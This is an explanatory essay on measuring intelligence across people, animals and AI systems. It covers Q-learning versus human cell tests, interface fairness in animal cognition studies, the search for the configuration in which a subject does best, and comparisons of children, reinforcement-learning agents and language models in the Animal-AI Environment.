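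This estimate is crude, as Insa Cabrera acknowledges. Most patterns in the test had only a few moves, which leaves little repetition to compress, so the estimate probably reflects mainly the length of the pattern. It also ignores the links between the cells. A pattern of "A, A, stay" may be easy to follow when A leads around a circle, but hard when A leads somewhere unexpected from each cell.

Both people and Q-learning scored lower as the exercises became more complex, and both correlations were statistically significant. Nobody used human results to set the difficulty of the exercises, yet the complexity measure weakly predicted human scores. Squaring the correlations shows that complexity accounts for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's scores and 7% of the variation in people's.

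Within each size of world, the correlation for Q-learning was always significant and ranged from −.39 to −.61. For people it ranged from −.13 to −.52 and was significant only with three cells and with six. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest this may be because people carry their experience from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning starts each one with a fresh table. A more ordinary explanation is that the algorithm was the same every time, whereas the 20 people differed in ability or attention, which would blur the effect of complexity. The team says it would need more data to decide.

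### Why people did no better

The team concluded that people and machines can take the same test with only the interface changed. They also concluded that this test does not measure intelligence properly, because its scores did not reflect what they believed was the real difference between the subjects.

This second conclusion is somewhat circular. The anYnt project wanted a test that did not depend on human standards, but its designers faulted the test because people had not scored higher than Q-learning. If a tie always counts against the test, the experiment could never have shown that people and Q-learning were equally intelligent. Still, any of the 20 participants could do countless things that a table of cell contents cannot, and the team says openly that it does not consider Q-learning very intelligent. This outside knowledge, rather than the scores themselves, makes it reasonable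 to suspect a test of general intelligence that can't tell the two apart.

Several of the team's explanations concern unequal conditions. Before the experiment, they tried 20 values of the learning rate with 20 values of the discount factor, and ran each of the 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. The algorithm therefore had four billion steps of preparation, while the people had none and were not selected for their skill at the game. But the team tuned the algorithm for sessions of 10,000 steps, and the exercises in the test had between 20 and 80. The best settings for a long session need not be the best for a short one, so the tuning may have helped less than one would expect from four billion steps.

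The team also points out that people can't be reset between exercises. This could help or hurt their scores. A person who has worked out in the first exercise that one symbol is good, one is bad and both move in a loop should have a head start in the second. Tiredness, or a wrong idea left over from the previous exercise, would lower their scores. Q-learning began afresh each time, so if practice had helped people much, they should have gained on the algorithm over the seven exercises. The analysis found no significant change in the gap with the number of cells (*P* = .656), although with 20 people it could have missed a modest improvement.

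In their 2012 account, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put more weight on the simplicity of the environments. There was no noise, and nothing reacted to the subject, so the number of situations stayed small enough to fit in a table. Many patterns were also very short. In the three-cell exercise, each pattern had a one-in-three chance of being a single action, which Good and Evil then repeated for all 20 steps. If that action was "stay", Good never moved, and the subject only had to find it and stay there.

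People scored 0.237 and found some of the patterns in the most complex exercises very difficult. If the test had been too easy, they would have tied with the algorithm at a score close to 1. The environments were simple for an algorithm that learns with a table, but not necessarily for a person. They required learning, within a few dozen steps, where arbitrary links led and when an arbitrary symbol would follow them, and people may not be very good at that.

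People are usually better than learning algorithms at applying what they learned in one problem to the next. The test gave them little chance to do this because the links and the pattern were new in every exercise. I think this is the most plausible of the team's explanations, but the experiment did not test it.

The team wonders whether the sample was too small. Testing more people the same way would probably not have changed the result, because the confidence interval for these twenty already rules out a large human lead in these exercises. More complex environments and longer sessions might have changed it, but the team doubts that they would have helped the human participants. Q-learning needs many steps to reach its best level, so extra time could have widened the gap in the algorithm's favour.

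### Task or interface

Most of these explanations concern the task, but the interface could also have produced the tie. The thick borders on the screen showed people where they could go but not where Good could go, so they had to memorise the links around the board as well as the pattern to predict Good's next position. The screen also didn't show earlier moves. Perhaps people were much better than Q-learning at finding patterns, but having to remember so much cancelled out that advantage.

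The scores can't show whether the human interface lowered people's results, because the team tried only one interface for each kind of subject. They do show that the interface was usable. People averaged well above zero and did worse when the pattern was more complex, as expected if they were engaging with the task.

An examiner could test whether the screen or the task caused the low scores by keeping the task fixed and changing the screen. One group might see the original squares, another the same squares with arrows showing all the links, and a third a record of the last few moves. If scores rose from 0.24 to 0.6 with the arrows, the original screen was a large part of the problem. If no screen made much difference, the task would be the more likely cause.

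The same change can affect the two kinds of subject in opposite ways. A record of the previous positions would save a person some effort. For Q-learning with three cells, adding the previous string to the current one would increase the number of possible situations from 18 to up to 324. The algorithm could then recognise more of Good's patterns, but it would have more rows to fill in the same 20 steps.

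Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, offer a useful way to think about this. They define a test's error as the average squared distance between its scores and the true value of the ability, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{test error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Variance is the scatter that comes from using too few exercises or stopping them too soon, and more testing reduces it. But if an interface lowers every person's score by 0.2, that is a bias, and testing a thousand people with the same interface would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

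They also distinguish two ways a test can lack validity. It can leave out part of the ability it is supposed to measure, or it can depend on other abilities as well. The cell test may leave out the reuse of knowledge, and it may also depend on memory for arbitrary links. With either flaw, people and Q-learning might tie. Trying several interfaces, which the next section discusses, would help to tell the two flaws apart.

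### Adding other agents

The team's own next step was to change the task. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) compare testing intelligence in randomly generated environments, which almost never contain other agents, to defining intelligence for life on Mars.

They propose the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which fills environments with agents that have already proved themselves. It starts with an environment μ and *m* agents, π₁ to π*ₘ*, all drawn at random with a preference for short programs:

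$$p(\mu, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m) = p_E(\mu) \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_A(\pi_j)$$

The first factor is the probability of the environment, and the product multiplies the probabilities of the agents. At first nearly all the agents are very simple. They then interact, and at each step an agent with average reward *R* dies with probability

$$d(R) = \frac{\delta(1-R)}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where δ and ε are small numbers. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that averages 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one that averages −1 has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. From time to time a new environment also replaces the old one, so that agents survive by being adaptable and not by mastering a single world. The longer this goes on, the more capable the population should become.

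Nobody could run the full process, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity and would take an enormous amount of computation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead suggest testing a set of existing agents, putting the best of them into the environments, and using those environments to test the next set.

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) tested a simple version with machines only in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*. They put six programs into nine-cell worlds: a random player, the program that follows Good, an "oracle" that can see Good's next move, Q-learning, and two related algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning. Players that landed in the same cell split the reward.

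The three learning algorithms collapsed to the level of the random player. Strong competition was not the reason, since the program that follows Good still did fairly well against the oracle. When the researchers removed both of these stronger players, the learning algorithms still averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps. The trouble was the size of their tables. Every extra player can be in any of nine cells, so each one multiplies the number of possible situations by up to nine:

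| Players | Possible situations, at most | Steps | Q-learning's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 648 | 10,000 | approaching 0.5 |
| Three learning algorithms | 52,488 | 100,000 | close to 0.2 |
| Three learning algorithms and the random player | 472,392 | 10,000 | below 0.02 |
| All six | about 38 million | 10,000 | about the same as random play |

Some drop was inevitable because players who share rewards cannot all score highly. The group of three also had ten times as many steps. But sharing cannot explain a score below 0.02 when the only player added was a random one.

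The learning algorithms did just as badly when all six players cooperated and received the group's average reward, because their tables were as large as before. Averaging also made an algorithm's reward a weaker indication of whether its own move had been good. In a contest between two teams of two, one member of each team typically averaged about 0.13 while the other stayed close to zero.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues write that it would be "extremely informative" to repeat the comparison with people in such environments. They guess that people would still cope and the learning algorithms would fail, which would show the difference they had expected in 2011.

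Such a result would be hard to interpret. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had objected to Detterman's plan because his board would have to pick questions that people can answer and machines cannot. Adding players until Q-learning fails comes close to doing the same, although the team had an independent reason for wanting other agents in the test. A random player also provides little social interaction. A person would do well by ignoring it, and Q-learning fails because it treats every new position of an irrelevant player as a new situation, which is a real weakness but has little to do with social intelligence.

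In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) define social intelligence as expected performance across a set of environments with other agents in them. They accept that the presence of other agents alone does not make a test social, and require, among other things, that the agents' actions and rewards depend on each other. The random player in the cells meets this requirement only weakly, by taking a share of the reward when it happens to land in the right place.

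Under their definition, an agent's social intelligence depends on which other agents it interacts with. In noughts and crosses, a subject's average result depends on whether its opponents play at random or perfectly, and on how often it meets each kind. Someone has to choose the opponents and decide how much each counts. They also measure only performance, so a generous or outgoing agent that earns little reward does not qualify as socially intelligent.

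The tie in 2011 and the collapse in 2012 both depended on Q-learning, which stores every arrangement separately and starts each exercise with no knowledge. The team noted in 2011 that better algorithms were available. A current AI model can use knowledge from elsewhere, keep track of earlier moves and ignore an irrelevant player, so neither result is much of a guide to how it would score.

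## Searching for the interface at which a subject does best

The 2011 experiment tried only one screen on people, so it can't show how they would have scored with a better one. Researchers who test animals often have this problem, and they usually change the apparatus and try again. In zoos and aquariums they often ask the keepers first because, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note, the most effective rewards and kind of contact can differ from one individual to the next.

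### Strings for gibbons, boxes for elephants

In a common test for primates, the animal has to pick up a string and pull it to get a piece of food that is tied to it and out of reach. Gibbons once did so badly at this that researchers considered them less intelligent than other primates. In an interview in *Different Minds* (Mirsky, 2016), the primatologist Frans de Waal blames the apparatus. Gibbons' hands are suited to hanging from branches, and they struggle to pick up a string that lies flat.

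In 1967 Ben Beck gave four gibbons strings with raised ends, and they solved nearly all of his problems. They took about 9 seconds on average to pull in food on a single string. In the hardest problem, the string ran round a peg, and the gibbon had to pull the end that first moved the food further away. All four solved it, in an average of 94 seconds. Raising a string makes it easier to grasp without showing the gibbon which end to pull, so it is a fair change of interface.

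De Waal slightly oversimplifies when he says the gibbons were suddenly as good as anyone else. Beck used raised strings throughout, so the comparison is with gibbons that other people had tested. Kopsch and Geissmann (2023), in *A cooperation experiment with white-handed gibbons (Hylobates lar)*, point out that Beck's gibbons also pulled when there was no food on the rope, so habit may explain their pulling. In 11 of the 12 trials they completed on the hardest problem, the gibbons began by pulling the wrong end. The raised strings showed that gibbons could do the task, but not how well they understood it.

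A failure can be even harder to interpret. Kopsch and Geissmann taught three gibbons at a Swedish wildlife park to pull a rope for food, and the gibbons succeeded in 581 of 624 trials. Each gibbon then had to pull two rope ends at once, and they succeeded in only 124 of 630 trials. None met the standard for continuing, but the researchers still ran the final test, in which two gibbons had to pull ropes about a metre and a half apart at the same moment. They never did so in 66 sessions of 75 minutes. Perhaps gibbons can't cooperate in this way, but these gibbons also lost interest when a single rope stopped working, and the link between the two ropes may not have been obvious to them.

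Elephants had a similar reputation for failing one kind of problem. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues gave bamboo sticks to three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and put fruit out of reach beyond the bars (*Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, 2011). The elephants used the sticks to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors, but never to reach the fruit.

The researchers then hung fruit on a branch above the elephants' reach and provided something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a large plastic cube, and the two females had an aluminium tub. For six sessions Kandula did not use the cube to get food. In the seventh he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and took the branch. The next day he used the cube nine times to reach food and other things. Later he fetched it from a passage where he could not see it when he entered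 the yard, and when the researchers replaced it with a tractor tyre, he stood on that.

Foerder and colleagues think sticks are a poor tool for elephants to reach food with, because elephants use their trunks to smell and feel food as well as to grasp it. When an elephant holds a stick, the tip of its trunk curls back and may close. This may deprive the elephant of the information it needs to find the fruit, whereas a chimpanzee can use a stick to extend its reach with little drawback.

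This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. A cube differs from a stick in many ways, and Kandula already knew the cube as a toy. The two females didn't solve the problem in 28 sessions, although keepers had trained them to stand on the tub and to push large objects, and one of them, when she was young, had moved objects to stand on. It is also debatable whether the cube is a new interface or a new task. It is a new interface if the task is to get food with the help of an object, but if the task is to extend one's reach with a tool, Kandula solved a different one.

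The length of a session can also distort a score. De Waal described to Mirsky a test in which animals put an arm through a sleeve and told objects apart by touch. Monkeys would do 100 or 200 trials without trouble. Two young chimpanzees did 10 or 20 perfectly, then wanted to play with him and tickle him. The chimpanzees did worse than the monkeys over a long session, but an examiner who stopped after ten trials would not have seen this difference.

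Gizmodo describes other badly fitted tests that de Waal has criticised. In one, a small mirror stood on the ground, so elephants could see only their legs and failed to recognise themselves. In another, chimpanzees had to identify human faces. They did much better when researchers showed them chimpanzee faces.

### Apes and children on the same battery

It's harder to make an interface fair when a human experimenter is part of it, as in much of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of physical and social tasks that Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, summarise earlier comparisons of apes and young children. The two groups had fairly similar physical skills, but the children were much better at sharing attention, cooperating and working out what others think.

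In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object to such conclusions. The people in these comparisons were Western Europeans, while the apes lived in captivity and had little experience of European ways of interacting. The title refers to *The Mismeasure of Man*, in which Stephen Jay Gould criticised comparisons of intelligence between human groups that were unequally prepared and often took the tests in unsuitable conditions. A child has followed adults' gestures all its life. If an ape has not, the same gesture from the same experimenter can give the two very unequal interfaces.

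The physical tasks partly test this objection. If the apes had been unused to tests or uninterested in them, they should have scored worse on the physical tasks too, but they did about as well as the children. However, a lack of social experience might lower only the social scores, which is the same pattern predicted by the theory that humans have special social abilities. Testing apes that grew up in close contact with people would help distinguish the two explanations.

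Later results give some reason to distrust the social scores. *The lemur baseline* reports that, on the same battery, lemurs did as well as monkeys and better than apes on the tasks about what others know and want. Few people would expect that ranking if the tasks measured social understanding well. Lemurs, baboons and long-tailed macaques all failed a task that required copying a person, although wild long-tailed macaques have local traditions of handling stones and so must be able to learn from each other. A human may be a worse model for a lemur or a monkey than for an ape. The task also involved shaking a tube or pushing a stick into it, which is difficult for animals with less nimble hands.

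Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to 18 monkeys and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as apes. The test may have missed a real difference, as it may have when people and Q-learning tied.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews 25 years of research, though not in response to Leavens and colleagues. Researchers found that great apes understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, and that they use this understanding when they compete. An ape might therefore do badly in a test with a helpful experimenter and much better in one with a rival.

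### A maximum over configurations

Finding the right apparatus for an animal can take decades, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo asked whether a test could do part of the search automatically. They assume that the examiner has a medium that works, such as a screen or a sound channel, and they vary its timing and resolution. They don't expect a procedure to design cages or choose between rewards such as peanuts and bananas. A configuration is one choice of timing and resolution.

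Timing consists of working time, which is how long the subject has to act or answer, and exposition time, which is how long the information stays available. The anytime test adjusted only working time, but more working time doesn't help a subject who had no chance to read the question.

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto, shows how much exposition time can matter. The numerals 1 to 9 appear at random places on a screen and then disappear, and he taps their places in numerical order. De Waal puts the exposition time at 200 milliseconds, while Dowe and Hernández-Orallo put it at 60 and say that many people could not recall the place of even one numeral in that time. Ayumu beats people at remembering positions at these speeds, but most people could probably do the task too if they had a minute to study the screen. If the examiner wants to measure speed, the timing is part of the task and should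 not change.

Resolution is how finely the interface divides the signal. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use the example of dolphins, which whistle to communicate and click to find their way by echoes. Both sounds appear in the same recording, but at different scales of time and frequency. A subject that receives a signal at the wrong scale may miss a pattern it could otherwise understand.

They define a subject's score as the best long-run result it achieves in any configuration. For a single configuration θ, the long-run result is

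$$L(\theta) = \lim_{\tau \to \infty} \Upsilon(\pi, M, \theta, \tau)$$

Here π is the subject, *M* is a set of tasks, and Υ is the subject's score on an ordinary test that uses configuration θ and lasts for time τ. The limit is the score the subject would settle at if that test went on forever. The final score *U* is the highest of these long-run results, where Θ is the set of all the configurations under consideration:

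$$U = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(\theta)$$

The 2013 formula takes the maximum only over interface configurations, and the score still covers all the tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a different measure, best-case performance, which takes the maximum over tasks. On that measure, a subject that solved one exercise perfectly would get full marks even if it failed all the others.

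Suppose the task is to put a set of numbers in order. In a fast configuration, the numbers stay on the screen for 0.2 seconds and the subject has one second to answer. In a slow one, they stay for 10 seconds and the subject has 30 seconds. One subject is a person, and the other is a program that reads quickly but loses its input after a few seconds. Their long-run scores might be:

| | Fast | Slow | Maximum |
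|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Program | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

An examiner using only the fast configuration would conclude that the program was far better, and one using only the slow configuration would conclude the opposite. The formula puts the person slightly ahead. Averaging the two configurations would put the program ahead, 0.55 to 0.45, because the average would include the person's failure to read numbers that disappeared almost immediately.

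Stopping too early can also lead to the wrong choice. The person might average only 0.05 over the first few slow exercises while working out what to do. An examiner who compared that average with the 0.10 from the fast configuration would discard the slow configuration, even though it is the better one.

Nobody can test every configuration forever, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo outline a procedure that approximates the formula:

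1. Start with an empty history.
2. Use the history to choose a task, a configuration and a length of time.
3. Test the subject on that task, in that configuration, for that time.
4. Add the choices and the result to the history.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the main part of the procedure, but the advice on it is only general. After a good result, the examiner should keep the configuration and choose a harder task. After a bad one, the examiner can choose an easier task or change the configuration. The search should begin with configurations that take little time and move on to slower ones.

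A single bad result doesn't show whether the task was too hard or the configuration was wrong, which is the difficulty Kopsch and Geissmann had with their two ropes. But if a subject that can do other things fails the simplest task available, the configuration is the more likely cause. A thorough search is slow. Ten settings each for exposition time, working time and resolution make 1,000 configurations. Testing them all would take about 17 hours at a minute each, or about six weeks for a subject that needs an hour for each, such as a plant.

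Choosing the highest of many short results can also overstate a subject's ability, a risk that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo do not discuss. About one random player in nine averages at least 0.25 over 20 steps in the three-cell exercise. If an examiner tried 20 configurations for 20 steps each and reported the best result, a random player would have about a nine in ten chance of reaching 0.25, which is higher than the 0.237 that people averaged in 2011. The formula avoids this problem because it takes the long-run score in each configuration before choosing the highest. In practice, the examiner should use the search only to choose a configuration, then test the subject in it again with new tasks.

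### Five levels of universality

The procedure assumes that the examiner already has a medium that works, knows what the subject finds rewarding, and knows who or what the subject is. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo define five levels of universality, with less known at each one:

| Level | Configuration | Medium | Rewards | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | known | known | known | known | an adult taking a familiar written test |
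| 2 | unknown | known | known | known | a program that can read a screen, but at an unknown speed |
| 3 | unknown | unknown | known | known | a conscious patient with no known way to answer |
| 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown | known | an unfamiliar animal |
| 5 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | a radio signal that may have an intelligent source |

At level 3, the examiner can still use rewards to find a medium. The tasks should start out so easy that the subject sometimes gets one right by chance, receives a reward and begins to pay attention. Kate Allatt was roughly at this level until people noticed what her blinking meant.

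At level 4, the examiner must first find out what the subject wants. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest observing its habits and the changes it resists, much as children do when they play with insects. This may not work well with a subject that wants very little or whose goals change. The examiner could also mistake a habit for a goal and then offer rewards that mean nothing to the subject.

At level 5, the examiner might not know where one subject ends and another begins. In a swarm, the intelligence may belong to the group rather than to any single insect. Searches for extraterrestrial intelligence have a similar problem. A perfectly repeating signal may come from a pulsar, a star that emits regular pulses, and a signal with no pattern may be noise. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would look for a signal between the two, in which later parts build on earlier ones, as in language. Such a signal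 would justify a closer look but would not prove intelligence. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, patterns called gliders move around like tiny organisms.

They conclude that a test that works for every possible subject in the physical world and finishes in a reasonable time is only a theoretical idea. They are more hopeful about restricted settings such as games and social networks, where subjects can act in only limited ways and an examiner may well encounter a completely unknown subject.

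A clever examiner might search faster than a fixed procedure. Job interviews and the Turing test both rely on a human in this role. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo prefer a test that adapts according to set rules, because an intelligent examiner may be inconsistent or unfair.

### When the search falls short

A subject's true score is its highest score across all configurations, so a search that misses the best configuration will underestimate the subject. Failures in many configurations don't prove that the subject would fail in the next one, but one clear success can show that it has the ability. Before Kandula rolled the cube under the branch, the evidence suggested that elephants could not solve such problems. His success showed that an elephant can, although the females' failures leave open how common the ability is.

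Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that the score is at most semi-computable. A search can keep raising its estimate, but with infinitely many configurations the examiner can never confirm that it has found the best one. The examiner can make the search finite by limiting the number of configurations and the time for each, but the result is only the best score within those limits.

Underestimation wouldn't affect comparisons much if it were the same for every subject, but it rarely is. Let *S* be the score an examiner reports for a subject, *U* the true maximum, and *g* the amount by which the search fell short. Since *S* = *U* − *g*, the reported difference between subjects *A* and *B* is

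$$S_A - S_B = (U_A - U_B) - (g_A - g_B)$$

Suppose a person and a dolphin could each score 0.80 with the right interface. Psychologists have more than a century of experience in presenting tests to people, so the examiner might get a score of 0.75 from the person but only 0.50 from the dolphin. The entire 0.25 difference would come from the search for an interface. Trying the same number of configurations on both would not necessarily help, because human examiners start with much better guesses about what suits a person.

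### When the search trains the subject

A long search can also produce a score that is too high, because the subject may learn from it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention the theoretical extreme of a universal machine, which can imitate any behaviour if it receives the right program. Some sequence of inputs would therefore make it as intelligent as one likes. An examiner who happened to supply such a sequence would be creating the intelligence that the test then measured.

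Ordinary practice has milder effects. One of Kopsch and Geissmann's gibbons, a juvenile called Edith, had 333 trials with the two rope ends, and her success rate rose significantly. The researchers gradually increased the distance between the ends from 11 to 62 centimetres. By the end, her performance reflected months of training as well as her initial ability. Ayumu had also trained with numerals, so comparing him with people who have never tried the task is misleading. According to de Waal, some scientists trained to match him, but with five numerals instead of nine.

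The cell test is supposed to measure how well a subject learns the pattern within each exercise. But a subject can also learn something in one configuration and use it in the next. If its score then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the examiner can't tell whether the new configuration suits it better or whether it has had more practice.

The examiner can avoid this with some machines by resetting them. Clearing Q-learning's table, for example, returns it to its state before the test. The examiner can then test it in a thousand configurations without practice in one affecting its score in another. The examiner should reset it only between configurations, not during a test, because the long-run score includes what the subject learns within a configuration.

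A reset works only if it covers everything the subject has retained. A language model's parameters may stay fixed while its harness saves notes between sessions, so the examiner must delete those notes too (a later section covers how much stored context can change a model's score). Resetting the machine doesn't erase what the examiner has learned. An examiner who tries hundreds of configurations on the same few tasks may end up with one that suits those tasks unusually well, which is another reason to use new tasks for the final score.

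The examiner cannot restore a person to the state they were in before the first exercise, but can vary the order of the configurations so that practice and tiredness do not always favour the same one. The examiner can also give each configuration to a different group, but this can hide individual differences. Suppose half of all people score 0.8 with pictures and 0.2 with sounds, and the other half do the reverse. The picture group and the sound group would both average 0.5, even though every person could score 0.8 with the right interface. To find out which interface suits a particular person, the examiner has to test that person with both, and the first test gives them some practice for the second.

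## Children, learning agents and language models in the Animal-AI Environment

Since 2019, researchers have been able to give computer programs experiments like those with the gibbon's rope and Kandula's cube in a simulated arena called the Animal-AI Environment, which people can play as a video game. Hernández-Orallo is one of its developers, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

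The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side. The subject moves as a ball one unit wide and normally sees only what is in front of it. Green and yellow spheres stand for food. Red spheres and red patches of floor end the attempt and deduct points. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks to push, and the software simulates gravity, friction and collisions.

The subject starts with 0 points and loses 1/*t* of a point at each time step, where *t* is the number of steps allowed. A subject that uses all the steps therefore loses one point. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues compare this to withholding food from an animal before an experiment so that it has a reason to hurry.

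The arena comes with 300 tasks in three variants each, nearly all adapted from research on animals. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, used them as its test. Developers could train their programs with the arena and its objects but did not see the tasks.

One task has a green sphere behind a transparent barrier. The subject can see the food, but if it goes straight ahead it will just push against the barrier. It has to turn away from the food and go around. Suppose the sphere is worth 1 point and the limit is 250 steps. A subject that gets there in 100 steps scores

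$$1 - \frac{100}{250} = 0.6$$

and one that pushes against the barrier until time runs out scores −1.

### Fifty-two children and thirty agents

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compares the scores of children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of these tasks with those of programs from the competition. One aim was to check the designers' assumption that people could solve the tasks, since a task that is easy with real objects may be hard on a screen.

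Most of the programs used deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with a neural network. Developers had submitted 61 programs, and 54 had complete results on the 40 tasks. The team excluded 24 of these for doing too badly on the four easiest tasks, which left 30. Of the 107 children with at least some data, 59 finished all 40 tasks, and the team excluded seven of them by the same standard, which left 52. The remaining programs and children were therefore probably better at the tasks than the full groups. The standard excluded a much larger share of the programs, but children who found the game hard may have given up before it could apply to them.

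The children played at home in a web browser, using the arrow keys. They watched a two-minute video explaining the rules and could repeat the practice rounds as often as they liked. The programs received the view as a grid of pixels and their own speed as numbers, whereas the children read their speed from an on-screen display.

Children also had twice as much time as the programs. In a pilot, five adults could not solve several tasks within the programs' time limits, apparently because they were still learning the game's controls and physics. The team chose double time as a compromise between too little and too much. If the usual scoring rule applied, this also halved the penalty for each step, so a child who took 100 steps to reach the sphere in the example above would score 0.8 instead of 0.6.

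To compare tasks with different numbers of rewards, the team converted points into a proportion of the maximum. The children averaged 0.61 and the programs 0.34. The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Level | What the tasks involve | Chance that a random program beats a random child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reaching food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2 | choosing the better reward | 43% |
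| 3 | getting around or over obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | avoiding dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | working out where food must be | 13% |
| 6 | earlier tasks with new colours or shapes | 10% |
| 7 | earlier tasks with the lights going out | 19% |
| 8 | remembering hidden food | 5% |
| 9 | comparing numbers of rewards | 14% |
| 10 | using objects as tools | 25% |

The percentages are the team's measure of effect size, which counts a tie as half a win. The groups differed significantly in every level except the first two. Both groups did badly in level 10, so the 25% there doesn't mean that the programs were good with tools. Even so, at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks.

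The two best programs, ironbar and Trrrrr, did better than about 22% of the children overall. They beat the average child on several simple tasks and in some mazes, but not when a transparent barrier was in the way. They ran into it and kept trying to move forward.

### What each group already knew

By the age of six, a child knows that a transparent wall still blocks the way and that a ball still exists after it rolls out of sight. The programs had to learn this in the arena, and many seem to have learned something narrower. Changing only the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling significantly changed their scores on a simple navigation task. Trrrrr, the competition winner, solved a maze with a Y-shaped fence but failed when the food and the starting point were moved relative to the fence.

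Everyday experience did not always help the children. In two tasks, the subject had to use a block as a hook to move food out of a red zone. Babies can solve a similar problem with a real string at about 42 weeks, but these much older children did poorly. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suggest that they struggled because the hook was too big to see all at once and the game had no action for pulling. A player had to turn away from the food and push the other end of the hook, or back into it, which made the task harder than the laboratory task it was named after.

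Experience with video games probably mattered too. The children's results formed two weakly separated groups, and children who often played joystick games were more likely to be in one of them. The paper's discussion cites keyboard games instead, but that link was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the main analysis, no age group did significantly better than another. Other computerised tests have found large effects of age, so skill with the controls may have hidden differences in reasoning. But each age group had only 7 to 16 children, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

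The programs had far more practice in the arena. According to the 2025 journal version of *The Animal-AI Environment*, Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million. At 60 steps a second, 70 million steps would take a person more than 13 days without a break. Trrrrr's developers also rewarded it for moving upwards, so it looked for ramps. This did not make it good at ramp tasks, and in one task it circled on a large ramp instead of searching for hidden food.

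Having speed as a number may have helped the programs when the lights went out. The two best programs beat the average child on two of these tasks. Children had the same information, but Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues point out that they had to watch the speed display under time pressure, while a program could keep track of its movement directly.

More training did not necessarily close the gap. Voudouris and colleagues later trained two standard learning algorithms, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, for 25 million steps on a curriculum that included one variant of every test task. Dreamer-v3 would still have placed 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, and PPO 61st, one place below a program that acted at random.

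A simple hand-written program would have come 27th, close behind Dreamer-v3. The program's interface gave it 45 "rays" instead of pixels. Each ray reported what kind of object lay in its direction and how far away it was, which a program that receives pixels has to work out from the image. The close result is therefore weak evidence about whether learning or hand-written rules work better.

### Language models in the arena

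*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks. All three language models could read images as well as text, and none was specially trained for the arena.

A model received a still image and wrote a short script. "Go(10);" moved it forward about ten units, and "Turn(-90);" turned it 90 degrees left. A third command, "Think", let it describe what it saw and plan its next move without affecting the arena. The harness converted each script into a series of ordinary actions and returned a new image. It also kept the earlier images and scripts from the same task so the model could refer to them.

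The team chose this interface as a compromise. Asking a model for a decision at every step would have cost too much. A more powerful command, such as one that moved the agent straight to the nearest green sphere, would have done the navigation for the model.

| | Children | Competition programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | moving picture | pixels at every step (84 × 84 for the two best) | one 512 × 512 still after each script |
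| Control | arrow keys | an action at every step | distances and angles in writing |
| Limit | double time | standard time | at most 30 scripts |
| Preparation | video and practice rounds | millions of steps for the two best | written instructions |
| Learning between tasks | yes | no | no |

The written instructions explained the objects and gave a good deal of advice, including that food might be behind the player, that transparent walls block the way, and that a player should collect yellow spheres before green ones. One of the 40 tasks tests whether a subject will wait for two yellow spheres before taking a green one, which ends the task. The advice reveals much of the answer to that task, which would have favoured the models if the children's video did not give the same advice.

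The models still did much worse than the children, who scored higher at every level. The middle half of the children's scores overlapped with the models' results only in levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, where the models scored very low. The models passed some tasks in the first two levels and only occasional ones after that. Their success rates never exceeded those of the ten best competition programs, although in levels 3, 8, 9 and 10 both did so badly that their results were hard to distinguish.

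Mecattaf and colleagues then added a worked example, with images and scripts from a practice level, to match what the children had seen in their video. They tested it only on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved in levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse in both, and Claude got worse in level 1 but better in level 2. These changes are weak evidence that the example made any difference, because each model had only 12 attempts per level, three at each of four tasks, and one extra success raised its score by about eight percentage points.

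### Is writing a command the same as steering?

Suppose a green sphere is 20 units away and 12 degrees to the right. A subject that goes straight ahead will pass about four units to the side of it. A competition program turns 6 degrees with each turning action, so it can correct this in two steps, and it can move forward while it turns. It also gets a new image after each step, so it can fix a small mistake almost at once.

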